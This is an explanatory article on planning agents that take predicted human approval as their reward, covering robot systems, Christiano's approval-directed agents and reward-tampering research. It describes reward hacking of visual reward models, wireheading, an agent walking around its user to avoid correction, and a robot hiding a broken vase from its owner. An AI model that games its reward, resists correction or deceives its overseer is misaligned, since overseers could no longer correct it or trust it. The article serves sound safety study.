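# Predicted human approval as the reward for agents that plan with a world model

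## What does it mean to reward a planning agent with predicted human approval?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that scores the agent's behavior, and the policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into what it does. Video games already have a reward in the form of points, but most tasks people want a machine to do, such as tidying a kitchen, have no built-in score. Designers have to supply one, and one way is to use a second model that estimates how a person would rate the agent's behavior.

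Some agents combine that estimate with planning. A planning agent predicts what would follow from several courses of action, scores each predicted future, and takes the course of action whose future scores best. If the score is an estimate of human judgment, the agent does whatever it predicts a person, called the overseer, would rate most highly. Engineers now build such systems mainly for robots, while AI safety researchers have discussed them for over a decade as a possible design for much more capable machines.

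### Three parts and one decision

The agent needs a world model, an approval predictor, and something that chooses.

A world model predicts what would come next, given what the agent observes now and a sequence of actions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes video world models, some of which predict future frames directly, while others predict compressed features that a decoder can turn back into pictures if needed. A rollout is one run of a policy, and an imagined rollout is a run inside the world model instead of the real environment.

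The approval predictor takes a description of the task and evidence of what happened (or would happen) and returns a score. In robotics, the evidence is normally images or video. Engineers build most robotics predictors on vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text together and can compare or describe them. Some early versions only measured how well an image matched the instruction, using an image-and-text model called CLIP.

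The agent can choose actions with a planner, which searches through candidate actions at decision time, or with a policy that has already learned from the predicted approval scores.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) combines the parts in a thought experiment. A building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Nobody can follow the long action sequences that operate it, but people can watch a predicted video of the result and say whether it looks good. The designers train one model to predict the video and another to predict what people would say about it, then search for actions that lead to a good predicted verdict. The paper calls this a simplified caricature. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) used much the same setup on a real robot arm, and one of the system's decisions shows how the parts work together.

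The arm has to pick up an unfamiliar object, such as a whiteboard eraser, and place it in a container. The system receives the arm's position and images from cameras on the wrist and beside the bench. A policy called π0, which maps images and an instruction to arm movements, proposes five short movements of ten steps each. The system adds eight stock movements, which shift the hand left, right, up, down, forward or back, or open or close the gripper, for a total of thirteen candidates. For each candidate, the world model predicts the ten steps that would follow and decodes them into pictures. A VLM named VLAC uses the instruction and each pair of successive pictures to estimate how much progress the later picture shows over the earlier one. The system executes the candidate with the largest total estimate and later repeats the procedure with new camera images. Each round takes about thirteen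 seconds, or roughly one second per candidate.

In 80 trials with four unfamiliar objects, this raised the success rate from 23.75% for π0 alone to 66.25%. Choosing at random among the same thirteen candidates failed, so the improvement depended on the ranking and not just on having more options.

In that loop, VLAC's score stands in for the judgment of a person watching the arm and saying whether it is closer to completing the task. The score is narrower than a real onlooker's approval, because an onlooker would also care whether the arm knocked over a glass on the way, and a progress score might not register that.

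### The formula

Written out, the agent's choice is

$$a^{*}_{1:H} = \arg\max_{a_{1:H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim W(\cdot \mid o,\, a_{1:H})}\left[\hat{R}(\tau, g)\right]$$

Here $o$ is the current observation, $a_{1:H}$ is a sequence of $H$ actions, $W$ is the world model, $\tau$ is one future drawn from it, $g$ is the instruction, and $\hat{R}$ is the predicted approval. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over futures, because the same actions can have different outcomes. The agent chooses the action sequence with the highest expected predicted approval. DREAMSTEER simplifies this by generating one future per candidate sequence and taking the maximum over thirteen candidates rather than every possible sequence.

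The hat on $\hat{R}$ marks an estimate. The overseer's actual opinion isn't in the formula, so it can affect the agent's choice only through what $\hat{R}$ learned beforehand.

Designers can also optimize ahead of time by training a policy $\pi$. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective, to maximize $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t}]$, the expected sum of rewards $r_t$ over time, with a factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $r_t$ is predicted approval, the policy learns to produce behavior that scores well without having to search when it acts. The practice runs can take place on a real robot or entirely inside a world model, as in *World-Gymnast* (2026), which prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each imagined video 0 or 1.

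It matters whether designers use the score to select among candidates or to train a policy. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that selection only requires the scores to rank the candidates correctly, while training lets a policy optimize against the score. The score has to be more faithful when the optimization is stronger.

### An invented example

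The plans and numbers here are made up. A household robot has been told to "put the red mug on the shelf," and its planner compares three plans. True value is the rating, from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give after walking into the kitchen and looking closely. Predicted approval is the number the agent computes.

| Invented plan | True value | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| A: carry the red mug to the shelf and set it down near the edge | 0.90 | 0.82 |
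| B: push the red mug to the foot of the shelf and stop | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C: set the orange mug in the middle of the shelf | 0.05 | 0.91 |

The agent executes plan C. If the world model predicted all three outcomes correctly, the mistake is in the approval predictor, which confuses orange with red under the kitchen lamp and scores a mug slightly higher when it stands well back from the edge. The search worked correctly, since C has the highest score.

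On plans A and B the predictor is off by less than 0.1, and a designer who tested it on plans like those would have been quite happy with it. But taking a maximum is not neutral about errors. A plan that the predictor underrates tends to lose, and the agent merely misses an opportunity. An overrated plan tends to win, and then the robot carries it out. (A faulty world model could do the same damage, for instance by imagining a mug upright on the shelf when in reality it would fall off.)

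This kind of mistake also occurs with real reward models. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot was instructed to open the middle drawer, and a visual reward model scored it as highly for opening the upper drawer as for opening the middle one.

Comparing more plans may not fix the problem. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) describes a robot planner in which an off-the-shelf VLM looks at imagined futures, corrects the plan (for example, by raising the gripper so that it clears the rim of a basket) and then ranks nearby variations. The paper bounds the value lost in a single decision by a sum of terms for how coarsely the candidates cover the options, how far the first proposal is from anything good, the world model's error, and the VLM's errors in correcting and in ranking. More candidates shrink the coverage term but not the errors of the learned models.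 Because the sum is an upper bound, it does not prove that those errors would stop a real system from improving. In the invented kitchen, though, twenty small variations on plan A will not save the red mug unless one of them scores above 0.91, and a wider search might turn up a plan that the predictor overrates even more than C.

### Judging, predicting a judgment, and imitating

A person who rates real behavior, a model that predicts the rating, and a model that imitates what the person would do are easy to confuse. An early experiment, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), kept them separate. People rated behavior by watching pairs of clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and choosing the clip they preferred. A neural network then predicted the ratings by learning to assign rewards that would account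 for those preferences. A policy trained on the predicted rewards learned, among other things, to make a one-legged robot do repeated backflips, from 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

The policy in that setup learned from human judgments, without imitating anyone. The raters didn't know what forces to apply at the robot's joints, and copying their behavior would only have produced a system that clicked on video clips. But they could recognize a backflip, which was enough to train the policy to do one. This is an advantage of learning from judgments. The drawback is that no human demonstration shaped the policy's movements, so only the score kept them close to anything a person would want.

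An imitator, by contrast, predicts what a skilled human would do in a given situation and then does it. This description comes from *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI built on the brain's learning algorithms. Large language models start out as imitators. Their first stage of training teaches them to predict the next word of human text, and they write by outputting the word they predicted, so a prediction about people directly becomes behavior.

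In a planning agent, a prediction about people becomes one more fact in the world model. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives the example of a man named Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that people who wait in the queue get some, but this doesn't make the observer want to join the queue unless the observer already likes ice cream. Similarly, a planning agent's wants have to come from its score rather than from the facts in its world model.

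A quick way to check this is to flip the sign of the score. Take an agent with an excellent model of its overseer and have it minimize predicted approval. It will now seek out whatever the overseer would hate most, using exactly the same accurate knowledge of people as before. So accuracy about people cannot be what makes an agent behave as they do. (Byrnes goes on to draw very dark conclusions about future AI, but this much holds without them.)

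Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) contrast two uses of the same sort of predictive model in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. An agent can use it to pick actions by their predicted results, but may then settle for people who only look happy on camera. A person can instead use it to predict what a trustworthy human would write, and then read the answer. Hubinger and colleagues thought the second use was more promising for safety.

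Robots often combine imitation with predicted judgment. Policies like π0 learn largely by imitating demonstrations. In DREAMSTEER, π0 proposes five of the thirteen candidate actions, the other eight are stock movements, and the predicted judgment chooses among them. When Cui and colleagues removed π0's proposals, the robot never succeeded. Imitation also limits what the score can select, because the agent can choose a badly overrated action only if something proposes it. A planner that searches more freely is less protected from such actions.

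### Why designers want it

Human ratings are slow to collect, and training needs many of them. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that using human feedback directly as the reward would be "prohibitively expensive" for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their experiments with Atari video games, people made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the policy trained on the predictor's scores for 50 million time steps, or about 9,000 steps for each human answer. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labor, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Once the predictor exists, each further query takes only computation. This matters even more for planning than for training, because it would be impractical for an overseer to grade thirteen imagined videos before every few movements of the robot.

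The older alternative is to write the reward by hand. For a robot that must put a bowl on a plate, Liang and colleagues say the typical reward combines a term for the distance to the target with a check that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. A bowl that lands upside down also passes this check. Lee and colleagues describe such rewards as complex and brittle. People have to tune them by extensive trial and error, then write a new one for the next task. With a general approval predictor, people can give a new instruction instead of writing a new reward. By November 2026, Liang and colleagues could survey 114 robotics methods that take a similar approach.

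A more ambitious attraction is that an agent can predict judgments that nobody ever makes. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that takes the action it expects its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length, even if the overseer isn't watching. If this worked, a machine could use careful human judgment to guide every small decision, and would only need to predict that judgment.

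Whether this reward works depends on whether it conveys human values to the agent or mainly gives it errors to exploit. The hopeful view is that people recognize good outcomes much more easily than they can define them, so a model fitted to enough of their judgments will capture most of what they care about, and an agent that maximizes the model's score will mostly do what they want. The pessimistic view is that maximizing the score leads an agent to outcomes where the score differs from human judgment, and that more capable agents will find more of them. For example, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a vision-language model's scores, and the predicted reward kept rising although the policy never completed the task.

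## Whose approval is predicted, and when is it given?

Suppose a household robot breaks its owner's vase while she is at work. It can leave the pieces on the table with a note, or it can throw them away and order an identical vase with her credit card. The note would annoy her, but she would never find out about the replacement. Which plan has the higher predicted approval?

What the robot does depends on what its designers mean by approval. It can predict the owner's rating of an action (hiding the breakage) or of an outcome (a vase on the table). The rater can be the owner as she is this morning or as she will be this evening, after the plan has affected her. The rating can be the one she will actually give or the one she would give if she were told everything and had time to think. A robot that predicts her actual opinion of the table this evening will order the copy, while one that predicts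 what she would say this morning about having a breakage hidden from her will probably write the note.

### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip experiment, chose a hypothetical rating of actions in the 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. In the essay on Arbital, Christiano names the agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh, and Arthur's choice is

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{rating Hugh would give } a \text{ after long consideration}\right]$$

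This formula does not include an imagined future. Consequences matter only because Hugh considers them when he rates actions. Christiano wants him to rate an action higher if he expects it to turn out better than another. DREAMSTEER gets its foresight from the world model, whereas Arthur has to rely on a prediction of Hugh's foresight.

Christiano compared Arthur with a goal-directed agent, which plans toward an objective of its own. If that objective is slightly wrong, the agent may never correct it, and the same may be true of subtler errors, such as a bad rule for reasoning about infinite quantities. Arthur's designers have to settle much less in advance, because when something unforeseen comes up, Arthur does whatever Hugh would most approve of. If he would approve of a search for flaws in Arthur's own design, Arthur carries one out. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up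 by Christiano, applies this to an agent that has been told to shut down but calculates that it could serve its users better by staying on. The agent shuts down if the users would rate that more highly.

The other advantage Christiano claimed is that Arthur fails gracefully. If Hugh is feeling apathetic and would rate everything superficially, Arthur behaves half-heartedly, Hugh notices, and somebody fixes the problem. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem instead.

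This is convincing for errors like apathy, which make all the ratings a bit vaguer. It's less convincing for errors that make one bad action look excellent. Arthur would pick that action, just as the kitchen robot picked the orange mug. Christiano conceded that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find those actions and take them. (The suggested remedy was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too.)

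### Three ways to define approval

Someone eventually has to write code that computes Hugh's rating. How hard this is depends on what the rest of the system can understand, and Arbital gives three cases.

In the easiest case, the system can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The designers can then ask it how Hugh, the overseer, would rate how good an action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The program repeats the question for each action. If the designers want the judgment of a wiser overseer, they describe one in the question.

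At the other extreme, the system can handle only perfectly precise statements, such as that a certain algorithm returns a certain output. Hugh's reflection then needs a mathematical definition. Christiano had written some candidate definitions and was hesitant about them, but he thought it was promising that any progress was possible in such an extreme case.

The remaining option is to learn from examples. Arthur keeps a record of what it has observed, and Hugh can rate any action at any time, including actions long past. Arthur predicts the rating each new action would get and takes the action with the highest prediction. Christiano was less comfortable with this option and wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high. One worry is that somebody other than Hugh might get access to the ratings and forge them. If Arthur were clever enough to expect this, it could start choosing actions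 to suit the forged ratings before they were entered.

Among current systems, World-Gymnast resembles the easiest case because it prompts GPT-4o in ordinary language, and the backflip predictor resembles the last case because it learned from examples. But neither predicts what a person would say after hours of thought, which Christiano's definition relied on to make the judgment a good one.

Hugh reflects for only a few hours because a person who thinks for long enough may change in the process. He might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. Christiano expected Hugh's values and beliefs to change little during a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions. A short period of reflection is also easier to predict.

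### The bridge

After designers choose the rater, they still need a rule for turning the rater's opinion into a number. Christiano shows how much this rule matters with an example in which Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold.

Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Driving across is best if the bridge is sound, and waiting is best if it isn't. Driving therefore has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur drives. Under this rule, a one-in-a-hundred chance of falling into the river counts the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance of picking a slightly slower route.

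Christiano proposes two repairs, and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can give a high rating only to what was best given the information Arthur had, in which case driving onto a bridge that might collapse gets a bad rating even if the bridge holds. Or he can make the ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. To put invented numbers on that, say that waiting at a sound bridge costs only 0.005, so it gets 0.995, while driving onto a collapsing bridge still gets 0:

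| | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Wait | 0.995 | 1 | 0.995 |

With these ratings, Arthur now waits, and it would keep waiting as long as the penalty for needless caution stayed below about 0.0101, roughly a hundredth of the penalty for a collapse.

These rules differ only in the rating convention. Hugh's values and Arthur's beliefs about the bridge are the same under all of them. Robot rewards that score a video 1 for success and 0 for failure have the same defect as Hugh's first rule, because they give 0 both to a robot that stops short of the plate and to one that smashes it.

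### When the agent can change its evaluator

So far, we have assumed that Arthur cannot influence Hugh's opinions. But a capable agent may be able to influence whatever produces its reward, in which case it matters a lot which version of the evaluator the agent consults.

Wireheading is an older name for one way of doing this, in which the agent seizes control of its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their brains, and forgot to eat and sleep. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a chess example. An agent that maximizes a function of the board tries to reach a winning position, whereas an agent that maximizes its reward signal tries to make its sensors report the maximum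 reward.

Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, calls this the "easy problem of wireheading" because it has a neat solution. An agent that predicts its evaluator's future output will favor the plan "edit the evaluator so that it always outputs 1, then do nothing," because it expects a 1. The solution is for the agent to run its present evaluator on the predicted future. The present evaluator gives a low score to a future with an edited evaluator and an unfinished task, so the agent has no reason to make the edit. Demski calls an agent that evaluates plans this way an observation-utility agent.

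DREAMSTEER has this protection by default. The currently installed VLM scores the imagined pictures, so a plan would gain no reward by replacing it.

Everitt and colleagues credit the solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, dealt with agents that are still uncertain about what they should value. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, Dewey's agent considers every possible future history $h$ of its actions and observations, and weighs it by the utility functions $U$ that the agent would believe in if that history came about:

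$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

The factor $P(U \mid h)$ lets the agent learn, but it also brings back part of the problem. Since $h$ includes the agent's own actions, the agent may be able to steer toward evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies such agents. An agent that learns its values by asking people questions may avoid a question, or phrase it to get the answer that suits its current values. To prevent this, designers must build the learning process so that the agent's actions can't shift the answer it should expect.

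### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues make the difference exact. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the settings of the reward function at time $t$, and $S_t$ for the state of the world. A standard agent making a decision at time $k$ maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t)$$

while an agent that uses its current reward function maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

The two sums differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$. The first uses the future settings, so the agent can gain by altering them. The second uses the settings from before the action, which the agent cannot change.

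They illustrate this with a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the designers want only diamonds there. By mistake, the reward function starts out giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the settings. There are also two squares that flip the sign of a setting when the agent stands on them. Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each type would do:

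| Agent | Visits the squares that change the reward? | Avoids the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Yes, it sets both signs to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike | |
| Uses the current reward function and plans around later changes to it | No | Yes |
| Uses the current reward function and ignores later changes to it | No | No |

Surprisingly, the agent in the middle row walks around the user to avoid being corrected. It has no incentive to give itself free reward, but it predicts that a corrected version of itself would fetch diamonds, which its current reward function counts as a loss. Scoring plans with the present evaluator removes the incentive to corrupt the evaluator but, in this case, creates an incentive to prevent the evaluator from being corrected.

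The agent in the last row plans as though its current reward function will govern all of its future actions, so it has no reason to avoid the correction. After the correction, it starts working toward the new objective. However, it doesn't prepare for the change. For example, it might wedge a diamond into a corner on Monday because diamonds are worthless to it, then be unable to get the diamond out on Tuesday, after the correction has made diamonds valuable.

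The result also depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that others cannot inspect the agent's reward function. If they can, the agent might alter the function to persuade them that it will cooperate.

None of this stops an agent from fooling its present evaluator while leaving it intact. Demski imagines a system trained to recognize pictures of finished bridges, which can score well by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. In a similar example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its lens. Following Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, they suggest scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera images. An agent that knows it taped a picture to the lens doesn't believe that the diamond is there. But this only works if the reward function interprets the agent's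 beliefs correctly, and the beliefs of a large neural network are hard to read.

### Protecting the human evaluator

If the evaluator is a person, an agent can't simply run a present copy of them. An agent that aims to satisfy a person may find it easier to change them than to do what they want, whether through deception, flattery or something worse. Demski calls this the "hard problem of wireheading."

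In 2001, Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) acknowledges that such a machine might alter people to make them express more happiness. An illustration in the book shows a machine that earns reward by helping a man and then operates on his brain so that it will keep getting reward whether or not it helps him.

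His solution is to judge the future from the standpoint of people in the present. A first system watches people and learns a model of the world, including them, without acting on its own plans. A second system acts, choosing among futures according to

$$U(z') = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} u_d(z_m)\big(h_d(z')\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of people alive when the second system starts, $z'$ is a possible future, and $h_d(z')$ is what person $d$ experiences in it. The important term is $u_d(z_m)$, the values that person $d$ holds at the present moment $z_m$. Hibbard's earlier version used $u_d(z')$ instead, the values that the same person would hold in the future under review. Brain surgery could raise the earlier score by changing those values, but it can't raise the new one, because the surgery would happen after $z_m$.

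To get the numbers, the system connects two points in its own simulation. It lets the simulated person of today explore the simulated future, looking and listening around, and then asks for a value between 0 and 1. Fixing $D$ in the present closes a related loophole, which is to create new people who are easy to please. (Hibbard says plainly that nobody could compute these equations exactly. They define a target for approximation.)

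But the agent shouldn't follow today's values forever. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want the world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that the system must relearn people's values at regular intervals. He builds this into the design rather than leaving it to the agent. Judging by the grid world, that may not be enough. An agent that foresees the next update and plans around it has a reason to keep people from changing their minds, or to interfere with the relearning. The agent would also have to ignore coming updates when it plans, like the agent that doesn't avoid the user.

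Another option, which Everitt and colleagues discuss, is to use the approval a person would have given if the agent had left them alone. The designers specify a harmless policy, and the agent predicts what feedback the user would have provided if the agent had always followed that policy. It then maximizes the resulting reward function in the real world. The agent gains nothing by manipulating the actual user, but it may disregard a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the hypothetical world.

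Christiano's Arthur, in Demski's reading, handles the hard problem the way an observation-utility agent handles the easy one. The human judgment moves inside the agent's decision procedure, where it rates each action before the agent takes it. The agent doesn't plan to increase the total approval it will eventually receive. (Myopic training, in which an agent gets no credit for the later effects of its actions, builds on a similar idea.)

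### Two robots and a broken vase

The vase example illustrates the contrast. It assumes that the robot's world model and approval predictor make no errors. The ratings are invented.

| Plan | Owner this evening, after the plan | Owner this morning, told the whole plan | Owner this morning, shown only a picture of this evening's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pieces and a note | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
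| Buy a copy and say nothing | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A robot that maximizes its owner's future approval buys the copy, because it predicts that the deception will work and that she will therefore approve. Knowing her better would only help it choose a more convincing copy. A robot that maximizes the present approval of a fully informed owner writes the note. It also predicts that the copy would fool her and leave her content, but it scores the plan by whether she would approve now if she knew about the deception, and she would object.

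The last column also uses this morning's owner as the judge, but the robot still deceives her, because she can't object to a deception she can't see. Fixing the date of the judgment is therefore not enough. The rater also has to be told what the agent knows about the plan, including anything a picture wouldn't show. Today's visual reward models are closest to this column, because they apply a fixed, present standard to images.

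Even a well-informed rater in the present can be manipulated. Training the predictor requires showing real people some proposals, and Arbital points out that an agent optimizing for their ratings might produce proposals that distort people's judgment merely by being viewed. This incentive is narrower than before, because it applies only when a person views an action, not whenever the agent acts in the world. Christiano reports that some safety researchers still consider it fatal to the approach. Alex Turner objects similarly that an agent built to find highly rated plans is in effect searching for ways to fool the rater.

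### The limit set by the overseer

Consulting the owner in advance protects her, but it also limits the robot to actions she can recognize as good ideas. As Christiano acknowledged, Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of its decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, even when other moves are better.

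Judging an action is easier than judging a whole future. Suppose an agent has to pick one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseer only needs to know which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the agent's evidence. Christiano argues that, in general, the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows, but nothing more. A person rating a future that spans billions of years would need to know far more, and might have to change a great deal before they could judge it.

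This requirement is easy to meet for a robot arm putting an eraser in a bin, but very hard if the agent knows more than any human does. Christiano's replies, in the essay on Arbital, mostly rely on the rating being hypothetical. Since nobody has to carry it out, the imagined Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than it is worth, with powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate very small steps. If Arthur makes billions of little choices a second about which chess positions to examine, and the imagined Hugh thinks hard about each one, the whole system could play much better chess than Hugh does. The overseer can also improve over time. Arthur can advise Hugh while he rates, or oversee a more capable successor itself.

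These replies raise a problem that the 2014 essay only partly addresses. The more impressive the hypothetical deliberation, the fewer real examples of it exist for a predictor to learn from. According to the follow-up, ordinary machine learning requires someone to actually carry out the reflection to produce training data, which in practice means about a week of work by people and existing AI systems. It leaves open whether a person could learn enough in that time to judge what the AI proposes.

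Demski listed two unsolved problems for approval-directed agents in 2018: how to trust the learned model of human evaluation, and how to compete with systems that plan ahead freely. Steven Byrnes returned to them in March 2026, when both were still unsolved. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and useful work by advanced AI might require billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be expressed in the terms of the AI's own world model, which people can't read. So the agent has to use a learned substitute for the human overseer, and Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the real person's.

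The other difficulty is that the person may not be competent to judge the ideas. Someone supervising an inventor from outside can wait to see whether the invention works, but a model of that person inside the inventor's head has to predict approval or disapproval of each half-formed idea as it arises, including ideas in nanotechnology that the person lacks the vocabulary for. If the model predicts disapproval of everything the person wouldn't understand, the inventor can't make progress. If it predicts approval because similar ideas have worked before, approval again depends on results, and the model can learn to favor a method that only appeared to work.

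Byrnes doesn't believe that Christiano's chain of assisted overseers will solve either problem, but he thinks the basic idea may be worth saving, since people who take pride in their honesty seem to act on something like it. In 2014, Christiano was cautiously optimistic that the overseer wouldn't need to be extremely powerful. They disagree mainly about how much help can improve a person's judgment. The experiments with tabletop robots can't resolve this because their overseers understand the task, though the robots do already depend on the learned substitute for the overseer's approval.

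## How do models learn to judge images and video as a person would?

Robots that act on predicted approval mostly get these predictions from visual reward models, which score images or video against a written instruction. Engineers either use an existing vision-language model unchanged or train it further on scored videos of robots. The methods differ in what the model estimates, so their scores mean different things.

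### Matching a picture to a sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training on captioned pictures makes each picture's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the angle between two such arrows as a reward:

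$$R_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the embedding of the current image and $\mathbf{y}$ is the embedding of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling." The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which reaches its maximum of 1 when they point the same way. A simulator renders an image of the robot at each step, CLIP scores the image, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on those scores.

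A picture of a kneeling robot also contains a floor and a background, which affect the embedding but have nothing to do with kneeling. To reduce their influence, the designer can add a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot." Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The reward with goal-baseline regularization is

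$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\right\|_2^2$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line nearest to $\mathbf{s}$. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula reduces to the plain cosine. With $\alpha = 1$, the only thing that counts is how far the image has moved along the line from "a humanoid robot" toward "a humanoid robot kneeling." Most values in between gave a better reward than either extreme.

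The main experiment used the plain cosine to teach a simulated humanoid eight poses. The humanoid learned to kneel, sit in a lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, all with a 100% success rate. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of runs, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged 100 runs per pose and counted a run as successful if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round. The other two poses look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP probably couldn't distinguish them from it.

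CLIP's reward also depended heavily on how the scene looked, because CLIP needed pictures that resembled the photographs it had learned from. In the simulator's original colors, the humanoid learned to kneel in only 36% of runs. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

Larger models judged images better. Rocamonde and colleagues compared the reward with human labels marking which images showed the goal, using a distance that for such tasks equals $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between rewards and labels. The distance shrank smoothly as the CLIP model grew, but success at kneeling jumped from 0% with the three smaller models to 100% with the largest. A designer would have had trouble guessing from the distance alone when training would start to work. Baumli and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported in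 2023, in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, that larger CLIP-type models gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents.

CLIP's score can only loosely be called predicted approval. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, but those people weren't rating behavior. It estimates whether a sentence fits a picture, so its score reflects a person's approval only if the sentence describes what that person wants.

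### Asking for a verdict

CLIP scores one still image, so it can't tell whether a robot is picking up a cup or putting it down. Newer VLMs accept whole videos and can answer questions about them, so engineers can choose what to ask. In their survey, Liang and colleagues sort methods by what the score indicates: whether the robot has finished the task, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how much remains (for example, in seconds). Some models provide several of these scores at once.

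Some methods need no further training. TOPReward prompts a VLM to judge from the video whether the robot completes the task, and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward. GVL shuffles the video's frames, then prompts the VLM to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each one. Without shuffling, the VLM could give later frames higher scores just because they come later.

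Robo-Dopamine uses a VLM trained to compare a picture from before a movement with one from after it. The VLM returns a number between −1 and 1, called a hop. A positive hop is a fraction of the distance still to go, and a negative hop is a fraction of the progress already made. If a robot is halfway through its task, a hop of 0.5 raises the progress estimate to 75%, while a hop of −0.5 lowers it to 25%. Chaining the hops gives a running estimate that stays between 0 and 100%.

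### RoboReward: a grade from 1 to 5

Training a VLM to grade robots requires examples of bad work, and these are scarce. Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection, holds about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot, but people recorded them to teach robots what to do, so nearly all of them succeed. A model trained only on these demonstrations would get little training in giving low grades.

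Lee and colleagues built RoboReward in January 2026, using two techniques to turn videos of successful robots into examples of failure. The first pairs a video with new instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove is a success if that was the instruction, a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot. A series of language models describes the video, proposes the new instructions and discards pairs whose grade doesn't fit. The second technique cuts the video short, so that the robot appears to stop partway through the original task. They also added real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people at many sites run robot policies on tasks of their choosing and score the results from 0 to 100.

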